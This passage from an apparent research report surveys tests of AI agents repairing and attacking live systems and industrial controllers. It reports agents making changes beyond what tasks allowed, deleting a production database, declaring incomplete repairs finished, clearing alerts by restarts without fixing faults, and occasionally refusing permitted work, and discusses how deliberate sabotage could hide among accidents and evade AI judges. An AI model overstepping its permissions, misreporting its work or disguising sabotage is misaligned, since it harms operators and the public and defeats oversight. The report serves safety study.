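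A separate experiment found that models can fail to use decisive information even when it is present in their internal activations. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied guard models, which read an agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. They used pairs of records in which the messages and the final action were identical and only the tool's description differed. Three guard models did no better than chance at rating the unsafe record as more dangerous. Yet the researchers could identify the unsafe record in up to 94% of pairs by reading the guards' activations directly.

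### Why a list of forbidden commands fails in both directions

A list of blocked actions long enough to prevent serious damage will also prevent repairs. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email. It completed 14 on average without restrictions. When they blocked every action that changes anything, it completed none, because every task required the agent to write something. When they blocked only deletion, it completed about 12, but the rule did not stop it from following an instruction in an inbox message to forward emails about security weaknesses.

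The prototype was small and its model is now old, but a better model would still have completed nothing under the broad ban. Repair agents have the same problem, since most repairs change something, and a change such as restarting a service or rolling back a release can either end an outage or start one.

Off-the-shelf content filters also have this problem. Taukoor and colleagues tested two on their wider set of commands, without giving them rules or machine state. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of those 28, but it also flagged 26 of the 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless under normal conditions. Developers of language models face a similar choice, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse repair work.

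Conversely, a saboteur may need only permitted commands. In December 2015, a year before the Kyiv blackout, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that they operated circuit breakers remotely through the companies' existing remote-access tools or control software. The companies believed that the attackers had obtained legitimate login details beforehand. The attack was not subtle, and the attackers wiped computers afterwards, but causing the blackout took no unusual command. Grid operators have to open breakers themselves, for example to make a line safe for repair, so no utility could put that command on a forbidden list.

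### Purpose and authority

Checking the machine's state can catch commands that would break a safety rule, but it does not reveal why someone sent a command that breaks none. Stopping a pump may be equally safe for the pump whether a technician needs to replace a seal or a saboteur wants to cut off a town's water. Interlocks protect people and equipment from hazards that their designers anticipated, and most do not check whether a shutdown is necessary.

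Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argue that for computer agents in general, the same action can be legitimate or malicious. One of them reviewed all 45 malicious tasks in two standard tests of whether planted text can hijack an agent, and for every task could think of an ordinary reason why a legitimate user might want the same thing. Making an outsider the owner of a software project, for example, could be an attack or the normal way to bring in a new technical lead. The review does not show how likely such innocent explanations are in practice.

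Even a full investigation may not establish the purpose of a change. In February 2021, an employee at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a chemical that controls acidity, rise to a dangerous level and quickly changed it back. The local sheriff blamed a "bad actor", and officials cited the case for years as an attempt to poison a town. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, and that a former city manager said the employee had probably caused the change. An industry group had suggested early on that someone might have meant to make a small adjustment and failed to delete the old digits. A state check could have rejected the new setting as dangerous whatever the cause, but it could not have identified the cause.

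Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the agent's authority, even when the machine is in the same state. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for evaluating the actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. A model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and still recommend something unacceptable because it relied on a doubtful flow reading, skipped a required step or exceeded its authority. In one test case, the model has to refer the problem to someone else even if it knows a useful fix. So far the method covers only two example plants, a reactor and a distillation column.

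Ten of the commands in Taukoor and colleagues' set included an unsupported claim that someone had approved them. A model can detect such a claim in the text, but it needs another source to check whether the approval exists.

An agent with better procedures still needs to know what a request is for. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reusable "skills", instructions that help an agent do legitimate tasks better, also led agents to take more unsafe actions when the request was harmful. This happened across five models and three sets of tests. The tests did not involve infrastructure, but a saved repair procedure is a skill of this kind, and an agent could follow it just as competently on working equipment and damage it.

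### Harm that builds up

Some damage comes from a long series of actions, each of which is acceptable. For example, an engineer who looked at any single start of a power plant would find a normal operation. Kumar, Besuner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Power Plant Cycling Costs* that each shutdown and restart changes the heat and pressure, which strains the boiler, steam lines and turbine. The failure rate may not rise at first, but important parts eventually begin to break.

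Suppose each start uses up a thousandth of a steam pipe's life. A rule applied to each start separately will allow all of them, including the thousandth, when the pipe is due to fail. σ(c, s) can cover this case if the state s includes the pipe's whole history, but machine state usually means current readings such as temperature and pressure, which don't show how much life a pipe has left.

Software agents can cause harm in a similar way, though often through a combination of different actions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action may be fine on its own, but together they can leak the passwords. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that ordinary access control does not help much here, because it usually checks whether an agent may take an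 action without checking what the agent did before.

*AgentHazard* (2026) tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks split into steps that look legitimate. The model Qwen3-Coder, running in the coding tool Claude Code, carried out the harmful task in about 74% of cases. These were computer tasks, so the figure does not measure how often an agent would damage a plant.

A system that checks commands before execution can enforce a limit on a running total only if it keeps the total. Ray's example is a daily cap on payments to one recipient, which requires a record of what the agent has already sent that day. A power company could count a plant's starts in the same way, but it would also need to estimate the damage, because Kumar and colleagues found that the time to failure depends on how worn the parts already are and on the type and frequency of the starts. The company would still have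 to find out why the plant had started so often, since operators can have good commercial reasons for wearing out their equipment faster.

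## How well AI agents repair live systems, and the damage failed repairs cause

An AI agent that knows a site well and has permission to change it can still repair it badly. In recent tests on live software, agents often found a fault but chose the wrong fix, or fixed it and broke something else. The tests cover cloud services and databases, which researchers can easily break and rebuild, so the results are only indirect evidence about industrial plants.

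### How a repair test works

Researchers start an application in a test environment and send it simulated user traffic. A program then introduces a fault, such as a wrong network setting. The agent gets tools for reading telemetry and changing the system, but nobody tells it what the fault is. When the agent reports that it has finished or runs out of time, another program checks whether the service has recovered.

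*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems of this kind on Kubernetes, with faults ranging from misconfigured applications to failing disks. It can also add "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a component that crashes and recovers by itself.

The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it extends. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then signals that it has finished the repair, and ordinary programs check that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

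A poorly designed check can reward an agent for hiding a fault. In 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier test, repeatedly restarting components cleared the alert without fixing the fault. In some earlier tests, agents could also find the program causing the fault and switch it off. SREGym hides that program from the agent, and its checks examine the live system instead of the alerts.

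Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a research agent called Stratus that its developers designed for SRE. Each agent tried every problem three times. These are the results without noise:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses | Successful repairs | Repairs after a correct diagnosis | Repairs after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
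| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

A correct diagnosis helped every agent, but between 11% and 32% of the repairs that followed one still failed. More surprisingly, agents often restored a service after getting the cause wrong (last column), so a successful repair doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied the usual fix without knowing why it worked. In other cases they saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Stratus with Sonnet made 3.8 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

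Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis score, because agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. They also did badly when the fault was in the hardware. In one problem, a disk returned occasional errors, but Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed examining the disk. An agent with the same habit in a plant might keep adjusting a controller's program when the cause was a sticking valve.

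### Incident-Arena and its two gates

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for a successful repair. Its 20 tasks use three applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service modelled on Slack. Ten models each made three attempts at every task at each available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. An agent has an hour and narrow permissions. In some tasks it can use only a few operator controls, while in others it can inspect selected components or rebuild one service.

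A repair passes only if it clears both an outcome gate and a safety gate. The outcome gate checks whether the service has recovered. For three minutes after the agent stops, the test keeps sending traffic and compares the service's speed, errors and completed requests with those of a healthy system. The safety gate checks whether the fix holds when the test restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data and safeguards intact.

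The safety gate rejects several shortcuts that would silence an alarm. An agent could empty a queue of waiting jobs, which removes the backlog but loses the work. It could give an account that lacks a needed permission far more access than the job requires. It could also switch off the traffic so that no requests arrive and none fail. A hurried engineer might take any of these shortcuts, and so might a saboteur, who could then claim to have been clearing the alarm.

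The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of trials. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 28% and 39%, and Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 both scored 26%. A trial counted as failed if the model kept refusing the work as a cybersecurity risk, which happened occasionally. More reasoning made little difference. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a trial more than doubled.

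In many of the failed trials, the agent had applied the correct fix. Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 55% of trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. In about half of the failed ones, the agent stopped while the service was still unhealthy, often because it had not cleaned up a backlog or duplicate records left by the fault. In most of the rest, the agent failed a safety check, typically because it made a correct change and then kept adjusting. In 38 trials, for example, it corrected a limit on database connections and later raised it past the permitted maximum.

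Agents were also poor judges of whether they had finished. In the twelve tasks with more than one fault, they carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Nearly a quarter of all failures involved a change that the task did not permit. Where Fu and colleagues had a detailed record, most of these changes affected a subsystem other than the faulty one. Some may have been reasonable guesses, because the agents could not see the checks. But to the operator of a real service, an agent sent to repair one thing would seem to have altered another for no clear reason.

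### When faults keep arriving

Each SREGym or Incident-Arena trial ends after one incident, but an engineer on call may face several at once and has to deal with the effects of earlier repairs. SRE-Marathon was designed to reproduce these conditions, with about sixty faults beginning over an hour. The agent starts work every two minutes, and the test environment removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for linking alerts to it, a third for locating it and a third for repairing it in time, and it must complete these steps in order.

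Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in turn. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100 and earned nearly all of those points for linking and locating faults. The second-best was a fixed set of rules with no language model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

In one run, Claude Code found the right service, but it made two useless configuration changes and attempted a patch that the environment rejected. It then rolled back the release, which was the correct fix, but too late for the repair to take effect before the fault expired.

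With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine methods increased the amount of user traffic that failed or was slow by 24% to 51%, compared with a run in which nobody intervened. The same four methods reduced it with GPT-5.6 Luna, so the harm depended on the model as well as on the software around it. One method directed 35% of its actions at services outside the area the incident affected.

SRE-Marathon is deliberately hard, with about six faults active at any moment, and the researchers limited each run to less than $8 of model use. In shorter runs with five faults, one method linked, located and repaired 16.7% of them, compared with none in the full test. The 2.4% result is therefore a poor guide to how agents would perform on an ordinary shift. The test also found that an agent can leave a service worse than if it had done nothing. This finding is more relevant to sabotage, because those agents caused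 damage while trying to help.

### From a correct diagnosis to a wrong action

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, directly measured the step between diagnosis and repair. Their test, R2Act, contains 302 incidents from a demonstration online shop. A model reads the evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes a repair action and its target. The proposal counts as valid if it matches a repair the researchers accept for that incident.

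In one test, versions of Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM each had a retrieval system that supplied relevant information. The models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their proposed repairs were valid. Even when the models identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, between 39.5% (GLM) and 62.0% (MiniMax) of their proposed repairs were invalid.

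In incidents caused by faults in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address, the five models identified the right service at least 88% of the time, but none proposed a valid repair. Restarting the affected service does not help, because the lookup stays broken.

The 96 DNS incidents account for about four-fifths of GLM's invalid proposals, so the headline figure depends heavily on one kind of fault. Some of those proposals may have been incomplete rather than wrong. When Qi and colleagues ran Qwen's proposals on a live system, its DNS plans often left out the required target.

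R2Act's standard for a correct diagnosis is also fairly coarse. The researchers gave the true service and fault type to a simple program that always chose the same repair for a given type. It was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as the best model. Knowing that the shopping cart has a DNS fault is therefore not enough to choose the right repair, and part of the apparent gap between diagnosis and action comes from incomplete diagnosis. R2Act also did not measure damage, and many invalid actions would have been useless rather than harmful.

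*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did measure safety. The researchers created 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases and counted a repair as safe only if the database recovered without breaking predefined constraints. Human database administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, while the best of eight automated systems did so in 17.9%. Two of the eight were database agents built on GPT-5.5, and the other six used general-purpose models.

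Over all 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed the fault in 32.7%, recovered in 19.6% and recovered safely in 12.4%. This suggests that more than a third of the recoveries broke a safety constraint. Unlike in R2Act, diagnosis was itself a large obstacle. *DiagDBench* (2026), a later test with 454 expert-labelled database faults, also found persistent weaknesses in its agents.

Diagnosis and safe action are therefore partly separate skills. SREGym shows that better diagnosis improves repair, but an agent also has to know what its change will do, how far the effects will spread and when to stop. Subtle sabotage takes the same foresight, so an agent that cannot predict the effects of its own repairs would probably be bad at sabotage too, even if it could explain exactly how the system fails.

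### Acting on the wrong thing

Agents can also cause damage when nothing is broken. Much routine maintenance begins with a short instruction such as "delete the old one", which a colleague would understand from context. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle such instructions. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service or silencing an alert, with 32 versions of each instruction, from precise to very vague. They tested five combinations of model and software, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and the agents ran without human approval.

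When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the combination. The share falls to 27.0% to 46.3% when counting all runs, including the many in which an agent asked a question or stopped without acting. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the higher figures as shares of all runs.

The most important factor was how precisely the instruction identified its target. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. The potential for damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system, where an experienced engineer would normally be more careful.

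These percentages do not predict how often agents cause accidents at work, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made most of the instructions vague and used fairly small models. But the researchers based each task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, and cite real cases involving products from several companies.

One of those cases happened in 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on. A Cursor coding agent was reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, but it deleted the live production database and the backups stored with it. The car-rental businesses lost the use of the system. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent then produced an apology.

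Ji and colleagues blame the accident on an instruction that did not limit the agent to the staging environment. A clearer instruction might have prevented it, but the agent could not have deleted the live database without access to it. An attacker trying to destroy the company's data would also have targeted the database and its backups.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, and its count does not show how often agents work without causing damage.

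Engineers disagree about how far to rely on agents that make mistakes like these. The software developer Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call work and should call a person only when they are stuck, and he has founded a company on that idea. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that putting agents on call amounts to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and he expects this to cause strange new outages. The test results give his worry some support, since agents often fail to notice that they are stuck. In Incident-Arena, agents reported success after most of their partial repairs.

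### How honest errors can hide deliberate ones

Frequent accidents make sabotage harder to recognise. Suppose that a fraction h of an agent's repairs cause damage by mistake, and a fraction s cause damage that looks the same but is deliberate. The probability that any one damaging repair was deliberate is then

s / (s + h).

Sabotage is harder to detect when an agent's repairs often cause damage by accident. In a hypothetical case where 10% of repairs cause accidental damage and 0.1% cause deliberate damage, only about one damaging repair in a hundred is deliberate. An investigator who assumes that each one was a mistake will be right 99% of the time but will miss every act of sabotage. If accidental damage fell to 0.1% of repairs, half of the damaging repairs would be deliberate, and investigators would have good reason to look closely at each one.

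Better agents would cause fewer accidents, which would make sabotage easier to spot. But they would also be better at predicting what a change will do, which would make them more capable saboteurs. The tests do not show which effect would be larger.

An operator could also look for errors that are unusual for a particular agent. In Incident-Arena, the two GPT-6 models often failed by running out of time, while Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1 more often changed things they should not have. If an agent that normally runs out of time began altering unrelated settings, its operator would have a reason to investigate. This check helps only when deliberate damage differs from the agent's ordinary mistakes, so it would not help with an agent that often changes the wrong setting by accident.

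An agent's records may not show whether a failed repair was deliberate. Fu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search the records of their trials for attempts to pass the checks without doing the repair, such as knowingly choosing a temporary recovery over a lasting fix. It flagged suspicious behaviour in every model, but when the researchers tried other AI judges, the judges sometimes disagreed about whether a trial was an attempt to cheat. The judges had a full record of each trial, and the researchers knew the fault and its fix. After a real outage, investigators may have neither a complete record nor a known correct repair. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence, since a model can produce an apology like the one at PocketOS regardless of what led to the deletion.

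## How far AI agents can turn access into physical damage

Permission to change a controller does not guarantee control of the plant behind it. The controller may overwrite a new value a fraction of a second later, its protective rules may cancel the effect, or the value may have nothing to do with the process. An agent used for an attack would have to overcome these obstacles. In 2026, several groups measured how far agents get in a laboratory when given a harmful goal.

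### Real controllers and simulated tanks

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to computer simulations of four processes: a water tank, a heater, a tank whose level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. The simulations supplied sensor readings to the physical controllers and responded to their commands. This setup, called hardware-in-the-loop, let the researchers push a process into a harmful state many times without breaking anything.

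In each attempt, the agent started with network access to one controller. It received a short description of the process, a harmful goal such as overfilling a tank, a limited view of what the process was doing, and general programming tools. The researchers withheld the controller's program, the method of communicating with it, and the list matching its stored values to equipment. The agent therefore had to acquire by experiment most of the process comprehension that Green and colleagues thought an attacker would need. It had up to an hour and 100 actions, and was not allowed to reprogram or restart the controller.

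Five models tried every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 episodes. Before the first episode, the researchers left each system running for an hour to confirm that nothing went wrong by itself. They then used a script, written with full knowledge of the system, to confirm that the harmful goal was achievable. Because every system tested had a route to harm, the results measure how often agents find such a route and can't be used to estimate how many real plants have one.

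After each episode, a program used fixed rules to score the agent's progress from records of the network traffic, the controller's data and the simulated process. The agent could not see this score. The program did not use the agent's own account, which was sensible because agents in Incident-Arena had often wrongly reported success.

### Where the attempts stopped

Zhou and colleagues divided the route from access to harm into six stages:

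| Stage | What the agent had to do | Episodes that got this far (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Find the service through which the controller communicates | 191 |
| Read | Get valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Write | Get the controller to accept a changed value | 141 |
| Manipulate | Change a value that the control loop uses | 137 |
| Disrupt | Keep the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
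| Impact | Achieve the whole harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Agents achieved the harmful goal in 31.3% of episodes, and at least one agent achieved it for every combination of controller and process. In 98 of the failed episodes, the agent never read anything from the controller. In 62 others, it changed a relevant value but could not produce the full effect. In only five did the agent read from the controller without changing a relevant value. In these laboratory systems, which the researchers had deliberately left open to changes, an agent that could read a controller could almost always alter it too.

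Two of the four controllers account for 96 of the 98 early failures. Three of the models made 72 attempts on those two controllers without obtaining any data. The scoring counted a refusal as a failure, but refusals probably explain few of these failures, since 40 of the 48 agents that got stuck on one of the two controllers used all 100 of their actions.

The researchers call this obstacle "friction" and warn operators not to rely on it. In a separate set of 60 episodes, they replaced the four controllers with a software controller that used one common interface. Every agent then got as far as changing a relevant value, compared with 57.1% of agents on the real controllers. Agents that got that far succeeded at similar rates, 50.0% with the software controller and 54.7% with the real ones, so the easier connection did not make them better at controlling the process. The plant's owner gives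 a repair agent its connection, so this first obstacle would hardly affect it.

The second obstacle is the process itself. After changing a relevant value, the agent achieved the goal in 25 of 34 episodes with the single tank, 20 of 36 with the heater, 19 of 34 with the tank that combined level and temperature, and 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks. The four-tank goal was the hardest because the agent had to make one tank too full while keeping another within a normal range, and water moving between the tanks kept disturbing the balance. Agents often upset a process briefly and then lost control of it. In 40 of the 115 episodes where the agent kept the process abnormal for five seconds, it never achieved the full goal for thirty seconds.

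The control programs included protective rules that counteracted the agents' actions but did not fully prevent the harmful states. A rule that reacts when one measurement becomes extreme can miss a dangerous combination of less extreme ones. The rules also ran on the controller that the agents could change, whereas a safety instrumented system would have been separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend such independent protection where the consequences justify it, but did not test whether it would have stopped the agents.

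### One model far ahead

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 achieved the harmful goal in 38 of its 48 episodes, slightly more than the other four models put together.

| Model | Changed a relevant value (of 48) | Achieved the goal (of 48) | Success after changing a relevant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
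| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 | 5 | 22% |

In eight of its ten failed episodes, GPT 5.5 never managed to read the controller, so those failures had nothing to do with the process. Once it had changed a relevant value, it nearly always achieved the goal. Even with the four linked tanks, it succeeded in all eight episodes that got that far, while the other models succeeded in 3 of 25. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, disrupted the process in 20 episodes but could keep it in the required state in only five of them.

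GPT 5.5 was still not fully reliable. It succeeded at least once with all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts with only nine. Occasional failures may matter little to an attacker who can try again, but they could be a serious problem for a saboteur who needs the first attempt to go unnoticed.

The agents used a method close to the one engineers use to find which setting is causing a problem, but they used it to find a setting that would cause one. Their instructions were to change one thing at a time, confirm that the controller had stored the change, and watch how the process responded.

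The agents could also experiment freely, because failed attempts carried no penalty and the researchers restored the system afterwards. When GPT 5.5 succeeded, it typically needed 38 actions. In a working plant, a series of unexplained changes might alert the operators, as the constant faults did at Maroochy Shire. An agent that already had the plant's documents would need fewer experiments. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers used to need site knowledge in advance, and that capable agents can now recover part of it as they work.

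This conclusion challenges Green and colleagues' expectation that attackers would need a long time to understand each new site. However, the simulated processes had at most four tanks, and the agents knew from the start what each process was for. A real treatment works has far more equipment, its records may be wrong, and its staff intervene. The experiment therefore weakens the argument that a lack of site knowledge stops attackers, but it does not show that an agent could understand a whole plant in an hour.

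### What a clearer view of the process changed

A repair agent normally receives much more telemetry than these agents had. To find out how much difference this makes, Zhou and colleagues ran 90 more episodes on three of the processes, using the two controllers that agents had found easy to read. They gave the agents additional measurements, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent behaviour, but not the controller's program or the list matching its values to equipment. The researchers compared the results with the 90 matching episodes from the main experiment.

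Among agents that had changed a relevant value, those with the limited view went on to achieve the goal in 38 of 86 episodes (44.2%), compared with 57 of 89 (64.0%) for those with the richer view. The difference is almost the same across all 90 episodes in each group (42.2% and 63.3%), including the few in which the agent never affected the process.

GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its episodes with either view, so the whole improvement came from the weaker models. The other four together rose from 20 successes in 72 episodes to 39, and each of them improved. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, went from one success to six. Detailed telemetry seems to have partly made up for a weaker model. Successes rose most on the tank that combined level and temperature, from 13 to 24 of 30.

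The evidence that the richer view caused the improvement is fairly good but not conclusive. Model, controller and process matched across the two groups, and all four models that had room to improve did so. But the researchers collected the richer episodes as an auxiliary experiment, with only three attempts for each combination. They also added several kinds of information at once, so it is unclear which kind helped. In the abstract they describe the richer view as "associated" with higher success, and in an appendix they call the comparison a sensitivity analysis, but elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the richer view "raises" success.

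In a small trial, agents on the software controller succeeded in 3 of 12 episodes with a coarser view of the four linked tanks, compared with 5 of 15 with the ordinary view. This comparison is inconclusive. The researchers did not run every model equally often with the coarser view, and they treat the trial only as a diagnostic.

If the effect is real, it is directly relevant to repair agents. A technician who wants to keep a tank at the right level and an attacker who wants to keep it at the wrong one both need to see how the tank responds to each change, so telemetry that helps the technician will often help the attacker. Zhou and colleagues conclude that access to detailed telemetry should not automatically bring permission to change anything. The experiment provides less evidence about skill, because none of the agents had special training or software for repair work, and nobody measured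 whether the models that attacked best were also the best at fixing the same tanks.

### Attacks on whole networks

Each of these agents began with a direct connection to a controller. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether models could reach one on their own. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test site, a laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives. In the final test, they found the arm, took control of it and moved it. In one run, a model was acting inside the industrial control zone just over 16 minutes after breaking through the network's outer edge.

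A score of eight out of eight shows that each objective was possible, but not how likely a single attempt was to succeed, so it cannot be compared with GPT 5.5's 79%. Moving an arm is a physical effect but not damage, and the models needed a person's approval before any physical action. Some protections also worked for a time, though the models often found another way. Firewalls and security software slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote motor start.

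Much of what the models did would have been familiar to a maintenance engineer. According to Pogorelec, they relied mostly on the devices' ordinary functions and default passwords, and the main change was that one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. When a model altered an operator's display and nothing happened, it worked out why and corrected its mistake. The same persistence in troubleshooting would be valuable in a repair agent, so it is hard to remove without making the model worse at repairs.

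The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures related abilities with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without help. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and AISI reports that a newer version of that model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI describes the test networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The institute warns that its ranges are easier targets than real networks, partly because they lack "active defenders and defensive tooling", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

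Completing a range also doesn't show that an agent can hold a process in a harmful state. Zhou and colleagues point out that tests like AISI's mainly score progress through a computer system and do not check for a lasting effect on a process that a real controller is trying to correct.

AISI has since published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Despite its name, Zero Energy represents a corporate network, so the result doesn't show whether the models can control machinery. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Still, the two newer models did far better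 than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT 5.5 is older than all three, so its 38 successes in 48 episodes of the controller tests probably understate what the newest models could do.

### Plans and a real intrusion

Some tests measure only whether a model can plan an industrial attack. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, and the strongest open-weight model from the United States succeeded in 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check why some did better than others. One of the company's founders thought better supporting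 software would have raised the scores.

Nobody carried these plans out. In the tests on real controllers, even agents that had found and changed a relevant value missed the goal in 62 of 137 episodes, which suggests that many of the plans would have failed in practice. A plan can fail if it describes the right action but doesn't account for how the controller will react.

The intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey stopped at an even earlier stage. In May 2026 Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified an interface for managing water systems as a possible route to the industrial equipment. According to Pogorelec, Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find a target and plan an approach, though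 it did not invent a new kind of attack.

Unlike a repair agent, the model in this case had no working connection to the controllers, no plant documents and no view of the process. The Monterrey case is therefore better evidence about how AI helps outsiders than about the danger from an agent that a utility has installed.

### How large the damage could be

Disabling a national power grid would take far more than harming one simulated tank. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

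GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade, in which one failure leads to others, and then keep the power from coming back. The main limit on both is organisation, because the attackers would have to combine many different abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. Neither depends on a single difficult technical step that AI might suddenly make easy. The most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout, but the prospect of retaliation discourages them outside a war. GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier, and thinks the ability to enable them may be a more useful warning sign for developers.

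Many utilities might one day buy the same repair agent, and whoever controlled it would then have access to many sites without breaking into each one. That would make an attack across those sites easier to coordinate, but the attacker would still have to deal with differences in their equipment, their protections and the permissions they gave the agent.

Retaliation, the other restraint, depends on the victim knowing that there was an attack and who was behind it. A week-long national blackout would lead to an exhaustive investigation, but a pump that wears out early or a treatment plant that keeps having faults might not. The fear of retaliation therefore offers less protection against small-scale sabotage that passes for breakdowns.

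### Damage that anyone could see

All of these experiments gave the model a harmful goal, so they measure capability rather than propensity. They also mostly scored effects that an operator would notice. In PLCBench, an agent succeeded if it kept the tank too full for thirty seconds, even if anyone looking at the screen would have seen the problem at once. No operators took part, and the simulated equipment could not break.

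The goal with four linked tanks came closest to requiring concealment, because one tank had to stay in what the task calls a "normal-looking" range. But another tank was plainly too full. Zhou and colleagues also wrote versions of the task in which the agent could see a monitoring alarm, but left these out of the formal results. The published scores therefore don't measure whether agents become less successful when they have to avoid attention.

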